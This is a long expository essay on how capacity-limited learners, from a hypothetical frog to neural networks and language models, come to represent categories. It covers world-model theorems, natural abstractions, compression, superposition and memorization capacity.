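If we replace the combined task with one of judging whether salinity is above 6, the frog reports a probability of about 2% in the same pool, which again implies a salinity of 4. Depth appears in neither equation, so the answers fit every depth equally well. Twenty more questions about salinity would not change this, because a frog that stored nothing about depth could answer all of them perfectly.

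The theorem allows the frog to forget depth but does not require it. Johnston and Fusi predict that an animal trained on tasks involving three of five factors will still have information about the other two in its neural activity, though not in an abstract form. A tight capacity limit makes forgetting more likely. In the information bottleneck, if the variable to predict is the full set of answers, depth is irrelevant and the best code drops it.

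Two tasks can also depend on both factors without requiring the frog to represent either one. If both tasks depended only on 0.6 × salinity + 0.8 × depth, with different thresholds, the frog would need to represent only that sum. The sum would be useful, but it might not correspond to any natural property of the pools.

### Tests with recurrent networks and transformers

Vafidis and colleagues tested their predictions on recurrent networks, which update an internal state with each reading, and on small transformers based on GPT-2. They fitted a linear decoder on three quarters of a two-factor latent space and tested it on the remaining quarter. For recurrent networks, the decoder accounted for 96% of the variation in the factors, compared with 97% for a decoder fitted on the whole space. Transformers did well with only two tasks. Decoding was poor when there were fewer tasks than factors.

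As predicted, a recurrent network trained without noise did not form a two-dimensional map of the factors, and decoders generalized better when fitted to networks trained with more noise. Those noisier networks classified less accurately during training.

Decoding accuracy depended little on how often different combinations of factors occurred. The researchers trained networks on data in which the two factors were strongly correlated, so some combinations were very rare. Decoding across the whole space stayed accurate up to a correlation of 0.97 and fell sharply only when the correlation was perfect. A few exceptions were therefore enough for the tasks to separate the two factors.

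The network's representation depended on whether it had to answer all its questions at once. In another experiment, a cue told the network which of two tasks to perform, and it answered only that one. It developed a separate solution for each task, and the two factors could not be decoded. This limits what the theorem implies about animals, which usually do one thing at a time. Vafidis and colleagues suggest that brain circuits keep working out the answers to familiar tasks even when an animal isn't acting on them.

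### What an agent's choices reveal about its world

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers tasks that take many steps. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always observes the current state and can get from any state to any other. The *transition probabilities* are the chances of each possible next state, given the current state and action. A *world model* is an approximation of these probabilities. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action, given a goal and the history so far.

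Richens and colleagues prove that an agent's policy determines a world model if the agent has a failure rate of at most δ, and they give an algorithm for extracting the model. This failure rate means that the agent's chance of achieving each goal is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. A goal can be a sequence of up to n sub-goals, or a choice between such sequences.

The algorithm asks the agent to choose between incompatible goals. Suppose a lever opens a door 30% of the time. The agent can succeed either by having the door open at most k times in 100 pulls or by having it open more than k times, and its first action commits it to one of these. A competent agent will choose "more than k" when k is well below 30 and "at most k" when k is well above 30. The value of k at which its choice changes gives an estimate of the probability. If the true probability is P, the error in the estimate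 is at most

√[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

The table gives some examples.

| Maximum number of sub-goals | Failure rate | True probability | Largest possible error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.22 |
| 901 | 90% | 0.5 | 0.07 |
| 101 | 10% | 0.01 | 0.015 |

An agent with a high failure rate must still have an accurate model if it meets the bound on long enough goals. Unlikely outcomes are an exception. In the last row, the possible error is larger than the probability, so the agent may have learned nothing about whether that outcome can happen. Agents that pursue only goals they must achieve with their next step are another exception. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can be optimal even if we can learn nothing about the transition probabilities from its policy.

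The theorem is about information in the policy as a whole. It does not show that any pattern of activity inside the agent represents a transition probability, or that the agent uses a model to plan. It also takes the list of states as given and allows goals that refer to any of them, so it can't explain why a learner would divide the world into those states.

### Average performance, hidden states and memory

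Richens and colleagues assume that the agent sees everything, never acts at random and meets the bound on every goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) relaxes these assumptions by studying the agent's average *regret*, the fraction of the best possible success rate that the agent gives up. If an event has a 90% chance of happening, an agent that bets against it succeeds 10% of the time instead of 90%, so its regret is 80/90, or 89%. If the event has a 51% chance, the same mistake has a regret of only 4%. An agent with low average regret must therefore get most of the lopsided bets right, but it may still get many of the nearly even ones wrong.

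When part of the state is hidden, even perfect bets can leave the probabilities unknown, because an agent would bet on rain at both 60% and 90%. Nayebi solves this by having the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds. If it prefers betting on rain to a 70% lottery but not to an 80% one, it must put the chance of rain between the two. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) also extends the original theorem to hidden states and random choices, but describes a case where the transition probabilities can't be worked out from the agent's choices. If every state looks the same to the agent, its best policy doesn't depend on those probabilities.

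An agent that can't see everything may need to remember what happened earlier. Suppose its memory is the same after two histories, but an event has a 75% chance after one and a 25% chance after the other. The agent has to bet the same way in both cases, so it will bet on the less likely outcome in one of them, and its average regret across the two will be one third. Nayebi proves that if this happens in a fraction q of test cases, the agent's average regret is at least q/3. An agent with low average regret therefore can't often have the same memory after histories that call for opposite, confident bets.

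In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) prove a related result for agents that face several environments without being told which one they are in. If two environments require different actions at the same point, a sufficiently successful agent's memory at that point must differ between them. An agent is sufficiently successful if its loss is less than half the loss from taking the wrong action, after adjusting for the chance of reaching that point and how far in the future it is. The agent may treat environments that require the same actions as a single task-useful category, however much they differ physically.

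Yamin and colleagues tested this in a maze where a corridor leads to a fork. The agent is told whether to reach the end of the upper or lower arm, but in some episodes the "up" and "down" controls are swapped. Agents without memory succeeded 19% of the time. Choosing an arm at random would have given 50%, but these agents often failed to commit to either arm. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time.

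The researchers then trained a *probe*, a simple classifier, to tell from an agent's internal activity whether the controls were swapped. On the agent's first visit to the fork, before it had tried either control, the probe did no better than chance. After the agent had entered an arm and come back, the probe was 97% to 100% accurate for agents with memory and still at chance for those without. For some agents with memory, a decoder could also predict the next state at the fork from the agent's internal activity, much more accurately than by always guessing the most common state. In theory, such decoding is possible if the agent's memory is good enough to predict how each action would score on extra goals that test the next state, but recovery is guaranteed only for the differences that those goals test.

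### What a capacity limit does to the guarantees

These theorems assume that the learner performs well, which a tight capacity limit may prevent. Vafidis and colleagues extend their result to imperfect learners whose errors are independent between tasks and average out to zero. The error in the recovered position then shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/√N, where N is the number of tasks. But a learner with limited capacity performs every task from the same incomplete record, so its errors are unlikely to be independent. If the frog stores salinity and assumes an average depth, it will make related errors on every task that involves depth. Adding more tasks would not average these errors out, and the recovered position would converge on the wrong point.

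Richens and colleagues' bound gives no guarantee if an agent completely fails even one of the goals, but their experiments suggest that recovery can still work. They trained agents on different amounts of random experience in an environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Although every agent completely failed some goals, the average error in the recovered probabilities fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. The researchers limited the agents' experience, but did not test agents with too little memory to store the model.

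Nayebi's bound allows for complete failures because it uses average regret, but even with longer goals, its limit on the average error in the recovered probabilities is always greater than the average regret. With 20 states, the chances of moving from one state to each of the 20 must add up to one, so they average 0.05. Guessing that every transition has zero probability would also be off by 0.05 on average. For an agent with an average regret of 0.1, the bound is above 0.1, so it doesn't guarantee a better model than that guess. The guarantee for memory also weakens, since an agent with a regret of 5% could still merge histories that call for opposite bets at 75% confidence in up to 15% of cases.

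A learner may preserve order even when no theorem guarantees it. Suppose the frog has seven tasks on its coast of eight pools. Each task asks whether a pool's salinity is above one of the seven boundaries between neighboring pools, for 56 answers in all. The frog has only a one-bit signal, and on each task it gives the majority answer among the pools that share a signal. If the signal separates the four least salty pools from the four saltiest, the frog gets 8 answers wrong, and no other one-bit code does better. If it separates the middle four pools from the outer four, the frog gets 16 wrong, the same as with no signal at all.

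As with smooth payoffs, neighboring pools call for similar answers, so confusing them causes few mistakes. The mix of tasks also affects which factors a learner stores. If nine questions concerned salinity and one concerned depth, a frog that could store only one of them would generally do better storing salinity, even though depth is just as real.

Nayebi also proves that two agents' memories will group histories identically, apart from the labels, if both agents have almost no regret on the same tests and their memories keep only the distinctions needed for confident bets. A capacity limit favors such memories, as long as it leaves enough room to do well on the tests. Agreement between two learners is therefore not enough to show that their categories are natural, because the same tests would lead both to group together unlike things that call for the same bets.

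## Whether any category is natural apart from a learner's senses and goals

Agreement between learners with different senses and goals would be better evidence that their categories come from the world than agreement between learners that face the same tests. John Wentworth, an independent researcher on AI alignment, expects such agreement to be common. In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, he divides his *natural abstraction hypothesis* into three claims: many kinds of mind that develop under selection pressure in our world will come to use roughly the same abstractions, humans mostly use these abstractions too, and the abstractions come mostly from information that still matters far from its source.

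### What survives at a distance

Wentworth writes in *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* that everyday abstraction usually means summarizing whatever information in one chunk of the world is relevant "far away". The summary is often small. For example, a water bottle contains well over 10²³ particles, but someone who wants to pick it up needs only about six numbers, three for position and three for orientation.

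Noise destroys most of the remaining detail. Suppose a chain of people passes along one bit, and each person gets it wrong 1% of the time. The second person has 0.92 bits of information about the original, but after 100 steps only about 0.01 bits are left. According to Wentworth's *telephone theorem*, in any world where things directly affect only their neighbors, information remains relevant over a long distance only if every step conserves it almost perfectly.

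The information that survives over a distance can depend on the direction. Daniel Filan, the interviewer, imagines a house with one antenna that broadcasts *The Simpsons* and another that broadcasts the heart rates of everyone inside. Wentworth accepts that different directions can have different abstractions, and says his mathematics does not yet address which agents would converge on the same ones. The theorem therefore supports the claim about distance, but it is still a conjecture that many kinds of mind would converge.

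### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, define more exactly what a shared abstraction would be. A *latent* in their sense is any variable that a learner uses to explain its observations, whether or not it generated them. It is a *natural latent* over several parts of the world if it meets two conditions:

- *Mediation*: once we know the latent, one part tells us nothing more about the others.
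- *Redundancy*: any one part is enough to work out the latent.

Their main example is the temperature of a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. If two chunks of the gas are some distance apart and each has a million molecules, either one is enough to estimate the temperature to within about 0.08%, or a quarter of a degree at room temperature, so the redundancy condition nearly holds. The mediation condition nearly holds too, because collisions have erased any other connection between the molecules in the two chunks. If a piston can change the volume, the pressure may vary as well, and the latent has to include it. For a fixed amount of an ideal gas, any two of pressure, volume and temperature determine the third, so two numbers summarize a liter of gas with more than 10²² molecules.

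The two conditions also distinguish salinity from the frog's category of bad pools. Suppose we take two cups of water from one of the eight pools, which differ only in salinity. We can learn the salinity from either cup, and once we know it, we can learn nothing more about the second cup from the first. Salinity is therefore a natural latent. We can also learn from either cup whether the pool is good or bad for eggs, but that category fails the mediation condition. If we know only that the pool is bad, we can still learn from the first cup whether the second will contain rainwater or brine. Neither condition refers to a goal, so salinity is natural here in a way that "bad pool" is not.

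This sense of "natural" is weaker than it may seem. A code that gave the eight salinities arbitrary names would carry the same information and count as the same latent, although it would lose the order that veridical codes preserve. The definition also doesn't determine what a learner should store when it can't store the whole latent. Identifying the salinity takes 3 bits, but a frog that can store only one bit learns exactly one bit about the second cup whether it stores "good or bad" or "low or high". Wentworth and Lorell expect learners with limited bandwidth to represent natural latents, because a natural latent is the smallest variable that explains everything the parts share. That is a reason to store salinity instead of a list of molecules, but it doesn't favor one coarse version of salinity over another.

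Their main theorem concerns two learners, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world but may explain them with different latents. Alice can be certain that Bob's latent determines hers, whatever he uses, if and only if hers is natural. Bob's latent must include everything the two parts share, or it would not fully explain how they are connected. If Alice's latent is redundant, meaning she can read it from either part alone, it belongs to what the parts share, so Bob's latent must determine it. Redundancy is also necessary for the guarantee, because Bob might use the whole first part as his latent, or the whole second part, and Alice's latent must follow from whichever he uses.

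The theorem also holds approximately. For example, if someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and then another 1,000 times, the same side usually comes up more often in both batches. Wentworth and Lorell calculate that a person who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about which side will come up more often.

Natural latents do not always exist. Two single flips of the same coin are related through its bias, but a learner cannot infer the bias from either flip, so no variable meets both conditions. The theorem also assumes that Alice and Bob agree on how to divide the world into observable parts. A learner can tell that a tuft of hair came from a dog, but not that a single carbon atom did, so learners whose senses pick out different parts may have different natural latents, or none in common.

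### Which questions a summary has to answer

Critics object that a summary can be both small and complete only for a particular set of questions. For example, pressure sorts the possible arrangements of a gas's molecules into groups, but we could also sort them by which half of the container holds one particular molecule. Knowing the pressure leaves the odds for that molecule at fifty-fifty, so pressure would be useless to a learner that cared only about where the molecule is now.

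Pressure may be natural because it helps to answer more questions than other groupings do, but only if some questions count for more than others. The frog's eight pools can be divided into two groups of four in 35 ways. The division into low and high salinity gives some information about 16 of the other 34 divisions and none about the remaining 18. The same is true of the division into good and bad pools, or of one chosen at random, so no division is more informative overall if every question has equal weight.

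Wentworth's side answers that physics limits which questions a learner can do anything about. He argues on AXRP that an agent that wants to affect distant things will care about the information that travels that far, because it has no other way to influence them. A similar limit applies to predicting the single molecule. A molecule in air collides billions of times a second, and each collision greatly magnifies any error in its predicted path. Without almost perfect measurements, the best forecast of its position some time later is that it could be anywhere in the container. A learner interested only in that molecule would then do no better than one that tracked pressure, volume and temperature.

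This answer limits the objection but does not refute it, because it holds only when the learner's measurements are coarse and its question is about a much later time. An observer that could follow individual molecules, or that needed to know what would happen in the next trillionth of a second, would use other summaries. Natural latents therefore depend on the learner's senses and on the scale of what it needs to know. How much this matters depends on how widely learners differ in these respects, and all animals are far too large and imprecise to track molecules in a gas.

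Wentworth also points to how quickly children learn words. There are far too many ways to sort one-megabyte images into "apple" and "not apple" for a baby to find the right one by trial and error, yet a baby may need only one or two examples. Babies must therefore start with a short list of candidate categories, and adults must have nearly the same list. But all humans have similar senses and needs, so their agreement does not show whether the list comes from the world or from human biology.

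### A world of 36 pixels

The blog post *Abstractions are not Natural* argues that shared categories come almost entirely from similarities between learners. Its main thought experiment uses a six-by-six board of black and white pixels. A learner sees the whole board, moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. After a million steps, the learner scores one point for every black pixel in the top half and every white pixel in the bottom half. The board then resets to a random pattern.

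A learner with unlimited memory could use a separate rule for each of the 36 pixels. If training penalized long programs, the learner would probably use two categories, "top half" and "bottom half". Another learner might have the same senses and the same penalty for long programs, but score points for white pixels on the outer rim and black ones in the middle four-by-four square. It would probably form the categories "rim" and "middle". Knowing that a pixel is in the middle doesn't help predict which half it is in, because each half contains eight of the 16 middle pixels.

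The post concludes that learners share abstractions only if they have similar senses, environments, limits and goals. If the natural abstraction hypothesis needs all these conditions, it comes close to the post's "Trivial Abstractions Hypothesis", that learners will agree if they are identical.

In the comments, Wentworth accepts only that the environments must be mostly the same. Humans can't see infrared or radio waves, but both became useful concepts as human abilities grew. He says a classic way to falsify his hypothesis would be to find that learners with different goals or limits don't converge, even though their goals reward general abilities and they have acquired those abilities. A narrower learner would use only some of the natural abstractions. The hypothesis still has implications for narrow learners, because Wentworth expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set, with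 no continuous range of alternatives between them. A learner could avoid them by simulating every particle, which would take an enormous amount of computation, or by using other abstractions that take little computation but lead to mistakes.

Neither pixel task rewards general abilities, so Wentworth would not count the example as a failure of his hypothesis. The pixel world also lacks the kind of structure the hypothesis is about. Every board starts out random, so no pixel gives any information about another, and neither "top half" nor "rim" corresponds to a natural latent. Only the cursor's position and the 36 separate colors carry information from one moment to the next. The learner with unlimited memory bases its rules on those variables, and the limit on program length pushes the others toward useful categories. The example shows that limited learners can form categories with no natural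 basis, but not that they would do so in a world with more structure.

Another commenter imagines both learners playing on the same board. Learning each other's categories would then help them predict each other's moves. A category that one learner forms because it is useful can thus become part of the environment that others have to model.

Wentworth's condition about general abilities could make his hypothesis hard to test, because whenever two learners failed to converge, a defender could say that one of them was too narrow. A fair test would have to specify in advance which abstractions are natural and how capable a learner must be to need them. *Abstractions are not Natural* suggests measuring how different two learners' goals must be before their abstractions differ much, but its author had not found any work that did this.

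### Where the theorems get their variables

The simulations and theorems about many tasks raise the same problem, because researchers choose the variables from which they draw the tasks. In the simulations by Berke and colleagues, payoffs changed smoothly along a numbered scale of resources. Vafidis and colleagues' theorem is about flat boundaries in a latent space that they specify. Richens and colleagues begin with a list of states. With a different scale, space or list, the same reasoning would lead to different "true" variables.

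The frog's seven tasks were all about salinity boundaries, so a frog with one bit did better by distinguishing low from high salinity than good pools from bad. Suppose the frog instead has seven new tasks, each of which is to tell whether a pool comes after a certain point in a list ordered from most extreme to most moderate: 1, 8, 2, 7, 3, 6, 4, 5. The frog that distinguishes good from bad now gets only 8 of the 56 answers wrong, while the frog that distinguishes low from high gets 16 wrong, the same as with no signal at all. The best code is now the interface code, although the number of tasks and the frog's capacity have not changed.

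The results support the claim that learners will come to represent a variable if they face enough tasks organized around it. This claim is not circular, but it would be circular to draw the tasks from a variable and then conclude that competent learners find that variable whatever their tasks are. Whether real tasks are organized around salinity is an empirical question. We can investigate it without assuming the answer, because instruments can measure salinity without reference to what any frog needs.

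There is some reason to expect real tasks to involve physical variables. Salinity affects the density of water, its freezing point and how much water an animal's body gains or loses, so tasks that involve floating, frost or thirst all depend on it. If a pool affects the frog's future only through its salinity, no payoff can depend on anything else about the pool. But a payoff need not rise or fall steadily with salinity. It could be the same at both extremes, as it is for the eggs. Physics thus restricts which variables the tasks can involve, but the best categories for a learner with little capacity also depend on the shape of the payoffs.

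### Whether compression alone finds real structure

The need to compress might lead learners to real structure whatever their tasks are. In *The Information-Theoretic Imperative*, Dittrich and Kinne (2025) argue that survival requires prediction, that prediction requires compression, and that compression leads to models of the processes that generate the data. In a revised version, the last step depends on further conditions.

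They begin with the premise that anything that actively maintains itself in an uncertain environment has to predict. This is plausible, since an animal that reacted to dangers only after they struck would soon die. However, their proof sketch shows only that the animal needs more than zero predictive information. A frog that could predict only whether its eggs would survive would meet this requirement.

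From there they argue that finite memory makes compression necessary, because a record of everything a learner has sensed would grow without end. This is true of any long-lived learner, but the need to compress doesn't determine what the learner should keep. *Atomic Units of X* (2026) similarly notes that theories of compression and prediction do not settle how finely a learner should divide its knowledge.

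Dittrich and Kinne then assume that limited resources favor efficient codes. They define efficiency as

I(Z;Y) / I(X;Z)

where X is the input, Z is the code and Y is what the learner has to predict. The ratio is the share of the stored information that helps with prediction. If X is the first cup of water and Y is the second, then "good or bad" and "low or high" both score a perfect 1. If Y is egg survival, "good or bad" scores about 0.46 and "low or high" scores zero. Efficiency in this sense can't favor the natural category over the useful one, and it can favor the useful one.

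The most original part of the argument concerns exceptions. A learner that stores the rule "swans are white" has to add exceptions for black swans and gray cygnets. A model of how genes and pigments produce plumage takes more bits at first but needs fewer additions. For the frog, suppose that algae of a certain color grow in the good pools, but the color differs from one stretch of coast to the next. If each new stretch adds a 20-bit exception, and a rule based on salinity takes 500 bits in total, the salinity rule uses fewer bits after 25 stretches, but a frog that never travels that far does better with color.

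This is a good argument against unreliable shortcuts, but a useful category can be reliable. If the eggs tolerate the same salinities everywhere, "good for eggs" never needs an exception, even though the bad pools include both rainwater and brine. Dittrich and Kinne look for codes whose relation to the predicted outcome stays the same as conditions change, and "good for eggs" is such a code. They show that the costs of the two strategies grow at different rates in a simple two-feature case, and list a general theorem as an open problem.

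In the original version of the argument, the result should match reality instead of being a compact fiction because organisms with systematically distorted models do not survive, so the data have already been filtered. Hoffman's interface theory denies this assumption about survival. In the simulations by Mark and colleagues, foragers with interface codes drove out foragers that perceived the order of the resources.

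The revised version claims only that compression under changing conditions favors whatever stays stable across the changes a learner has experienced. What stays stable will tend to match real causes only if the changes affect different factors independently and the causes can vary separately. Dittrich and Kinne acknowledge that information theory can't establish whether the world meets these conditions. Where nobody can intervene, a learner may settle on a stable correlation rather than a cause.

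They also predict that a tighter capacity limit will favor stable structure, because a learner with plenty of room can keep adding exceptions. This can fail when the limit is very tight. For example, a frog with room for 400 bits could store exceptions for 20 stretches of coast, but not the 500-bit rule about salinity.

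## How a neural network shares out limited capacity

Researchers can test claims like Dittrich and Kinne's on artificial neural networks, because they can set a network's capacity and then measure what it keeps. One common limit is the width of a layer. A layer with 1,000 neurons describes each input with 1,000 numbers, called dimensions. If every feature needed its own dimension, the layer could represent only 1,000 features. But language models have to represent more than fifty thousand tokens (words and pieces of words) in at most a few thousand dimensions, as Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) point out in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*.

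A feature can correspond to a *direction*, a fixed pattern of activity across many neurons, so it does not need its own neuron. The strength of the pattern gives the strength of the feature. Features with perpendicular directions do not affect each other, but a layer has room for only as many perpendicular directions as it has dimensions. Storing more features than that is called *superposition*. It causes *interference*, because reading one feature also picks up part of any other feature whose direction overlaps with it.

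### The toy model of superposition

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built very small networks to find out when superposition occurs. Each input x is a list of n features. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1, so a high S makes features rare. The network compresses the n values into m numbers, h, and then tries to rebuild the list:

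h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Each column of the weight matrix W is the direction for one feature, and b is a list of constants that the network also learns. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Training minimizes the sum, over all inputs and features, of

Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where Iᵢ is the *importance* of feature i. It stands for how much the feature would help with some task.

With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network stored depended on how rare they were. When every feature was always present, the network gave perpendicular directions to the two most important ones and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four as two pairs, with the two features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged like the corners of a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU kept only as many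 features as they had dimensions, however rare the features were.

### Two features in one dimension

A frog with a single nerve illustrates why rarity matters. Suppose it must watch for snakes and herons, which appear independently, each with probability p. It could use the nerve only for snakes and miss every heron. Or it could use the nerve for both, firing it faster than its resting rate for a snake and slower for a heron. The shared nerve fails only when both animals are present, because the signals cancel and the frog notices neither.

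Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, calculate the losses for two equally important features of this kind. The calculation extends to features of unequal importance. If missing a snake gives a loss of 1 and missing a heron gives a loss of I, the snake-only nerve has an average loss of I·p and the shared nerve has an average loss of (1 + I)·p².

| Chance of each animal | Cost of missing a heron | Loss with snakes only | Loss with a shared nerve |
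|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 | 0.8 | 1.28 |
| 30% | 1 | 0.3 | 0.18 |
| 30% | 0.25 | 0.075 | 0.113 |
| 5% | 0.25 | 0.013 | 0.003 |

As long as herons matter no more than snakes, sharing is better when p is below I/(1 + I). This limit is one half when both animals matter equally and one fifth when herons matter a quarter as much as snakes. The comparison slightly favors sharing, because the snake-only frog always assumes there is no heron. If it assumed an average chance of a heron, and both animals mattered equally, sharing would be better only when p is below one third. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with two features and one dimension and found sharp transitions between the same outcomes. Depending on its rarity and importance, the second feature got the whole dimension, shared it or got nothing.

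The shared code depends on a decoder that treats rises and falls separately, as a ReLU can. When each animal appears 5% of the time, such a decoder accounts for about 95% of the variation in whether a snake is present. Shi and colleagues show that the best linear decoder accounts for only half of that variation, however rare the animals are. A researcher who used a linear probe could therefore underestimate how much information the nerve carries about snakes.

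If the two animals differ in frequency, the loss from ignoring one is its frequency times its importance. Ignoring an animal that is a tenth as common but ten times as important adds the same loss. The loss has no term for naturalness. We could replace "heron" with a grue-like feature, such as "a heron in the morning or a fallen branch in the afternoon". If this feature were as common and as important, every number in the table would stay the same.

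This doesn't show that networks give natural properties no advantage, because Elhage and colleagues supplied the features ready-made. The grue-like feature might be harder to compute for a network that has to work out its features from pixels or text. Natural properties could also gain an advantage through the data. The properties of a dog occur together, whereas most of these experiments used independent features. Shi and colleagues describe later toy models by Prieto and colleagues in which features that often occurred together took similar directions and helped to reconstruct one another. Even then, the network responds to how often features occur together, which is only sometimes a sign of real similarity.

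### Capacity goes where it reduces the loss most

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, measure what fraction of a dimension each feature receives. If Wᵢ is the direction of feature i, its capacity is

Cᵢ = (Wᵢ·Wᵢ)² / Σⱼ (Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The product Wᵢ·Wⱼ measures the overlap between two directions and is zero when they are perpendicular. A feature that overlaps with no other has a capacity of 1. The snake and heron directions are opposite, so each has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1), or one half. Three features spaced evenly around a plane each have a capacity of two thirds, and the five features in the pentagon each have two fifths. The capacities cannot add up to more than the number of dimensions.

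Scherlis and colleagues then ask which division of capacity gives the lowest loss. Among features that share dimensions, a little more capacity must reduce the loss by the same amount for each one. Otherwise the network could lower the loss by moving capacity from one feature to another. A feature gets a full dimension if adding capacity would keep reducing the loss by more than this common amount all the way up to a capacity of 1. It gets none if even the first small addition would reduce the loss by less. The common amount works much like the trade-off parameter in rate-distortion theory, which sets how much an extra bit of information must reduce distortion to be worth using.

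One model has been solved completely. The network has to output a single number, the sum of the features' squares, with each square weighted by that feature's importance. Suppose there are four features with importances 5, 3, 3 and 1, and the network has two dimensions. Each feature is zero 80% of the time and otherwise takes a fixed positive or negative value with equal probability.

| Importance | Capacity received | Value of a little more capacity |
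|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 50 |
| 3 | ½ | 32 |
| 3 | ½ | 32 |
| 1 | 0 | 8 |

The first feature would benefit more from extra capacity than any other, but it already has a full dimension. Sharing is best here only because each addition to a feature's capacity helps less than the last. If the features were nonzero more than a third of the time, this would no longer hold, and the best network would give one full dimension to the first feature and another to one of the two middle features. It would drop the rest, even though the two middle features are equally important.

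Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, compared the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues with an ideal code. When each feature carries many bits, the ideal code needs space roughly in proportion to how often features are present, so a feature that appears 5% of the time needs about a twentieth of a dimension. The networks came close to this, except over some ranges of frequencies where their arrangement stayed the same.

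How heavily the loss penalizes large errors also affects which features get capacity. Shi and colleagues describe a 2026 experiment by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, who trained a network with only 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of many rare features. Under squared error, the network handled half of the features and dropped the others. The researchers also tried raising errors to the fourth power, which makes a few large errors worse than many small ones, while keeping the features and their frequencies the same. With this loss, the network spread its errors almost evenly. Each feature used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features.

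According to Shi and colleagues, a neuron can respond to several unrelated features even in a network with a dimension available for each one, because random starting weights happen to assign those features to the same neuron and training leaves them there. Such a neuron is therefore not enough to show that a network lacks capacity.

### Frequency thresholds in language models

Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) ran the best recent test of these rules in language models, in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*. They invented 320,000 people, each with a randomly chosen birth date, birth city, university, major and employer, and mixed their biographies with web text. A model with 70 million parameters (adjustable weights) learned almost none of these facts when biographies made up 10% to 25% of the text. Its accuracy began to rise steadily only when the share of biographies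 exceeded 30%.

More training barely helped. When biographies made up 20% of the text, the model had still learned almost nothing about the people in them after seeing each biography about 3,000 times. Gu and colleagues explain this as a packing problem, in which a model of limited size reduces its loss most by storing whatever improves its predictions most per unit of capacity. Below the threshold, every unit improves predictions more when used for web text.

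This explanation implies that a model should learn more biographies if its training text covers fewer people but repeats each one more often. Gu and colleagues tested this by removing a random subset of the biographies while keeping the total share of biographies in the text the same, and the models memorized significantly more biographies. The method also worked with real biographies from Wikipedia.

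In another experiment, the researchers tested a real regularity by adding worked examples of calculating the slope of a line between two points. One short rule covers every such example, unlike the birth dates of imaginary people, but models again learned it only above a threshold that depended on their size and on how common the examples were. The experiments cannot separate frequency from usefulness. A language model's loss counts every token it has to predict, so a fact that appears twice as often has twice as many chances to reduce the loss.

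Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for a similar effect in the internal activity of three existing models. For relations such as a country and its largest city, they tested whether one linear formula could convert the model's representation of any country into its representation of the right city. They used the formula to edit the representation of one country and checked whether the model then named another country's city. Across relations and stages of training, the success rate correlated more strongly with how often the two names appeared together in the training data (0.82) than with the frequency of either name individually (0.66 and 0.59).

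Formulas worked almost perfectly once the pairs in a relation had appeared together about 1,000 times on average in OLMo-7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in the smaller OLMo-1B. This held whether a model reached the count early or late in training. The smallest model needed the most repetitions, which is consistent with a capacity limit, but Merullo and colleagues caution that three models are too few to settle this. They also measured how often names appeared but didn't vary it, so their result is weaker evidence of a cause than Gu and colleagues' result.

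Liu and colleagues gave the features in the toy model different frequencies and adjusted training to produce more or less superposition. With little superposition, the loss came almost entirely from the rare features that the network dropped. With a lot of superposition, the network represented every feature and gave the common ones stronger and less overlapping directions. In that case, the loss was proportional to 1/m, where m is the number of dimensions, unless a few features were far more common than the rest.

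Shi and colleagues compared this prediction with four families of language models, ranging from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. The part of the loss that depended on the width, m, fell as 1/m to the power 0.91 ± 0.04, so doubling the width nearly halved it. As they note, the analysis treats tokens as the features and examines only the last layer, which produces the prediction of the next token. The result is consistent with superposition in that layer, but it does not show how models divide capacity among the more abstract features in their middle layers.

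### Full memories and random images

A tighter limit might still lead a network to learn real structure if it mainly removes the network's ability to memorize. *Adding biological constraints to deep neural networks reduces their capacity to learn unstructured data* (2020) tests this with images made of random pixels. These images share no structure, so a network can learn their labels only by memorizing each one. Adding noise inside the network reliably reduced its ability to learn random images but had little effect on its performance with natural ones. An information bottleneck had only a limited effect. Combining noise, a bottleneck and neurons whose output levels off reduced learning of random images even more.

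This supports part of Dittrich and Kinne's argument, since natural images have regularities that take less capacity to store than a list of cases. But the constrained networks became worse at memorizing noise without reliably learning better features, and none of the constraints consistently improved performance on new images.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the limit in language models. They trained hundreds of models, with between 500,000 and 1.5 billion parameters, partly on random data that left nothing to generalize from. Memorization in GPT-type models leveled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter, so a model with a million parameters could store about 3.6 million coin flips. As the training sets grew, the models memorized until this capacity was full, then began to generalize and memorized less about individual examples.

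The figure of 3.6 bits per parameter varies with the model, the training and what the model has to remember. According to *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026), Allen-Zhu and Li earlier estimated about 2 bits per parameter from invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured about 0.78 bits for small transformers that had to memorize random labels. The timing of generalization is more relevant here, because it suggests that models learn shared patterns when they can no longer store every case.

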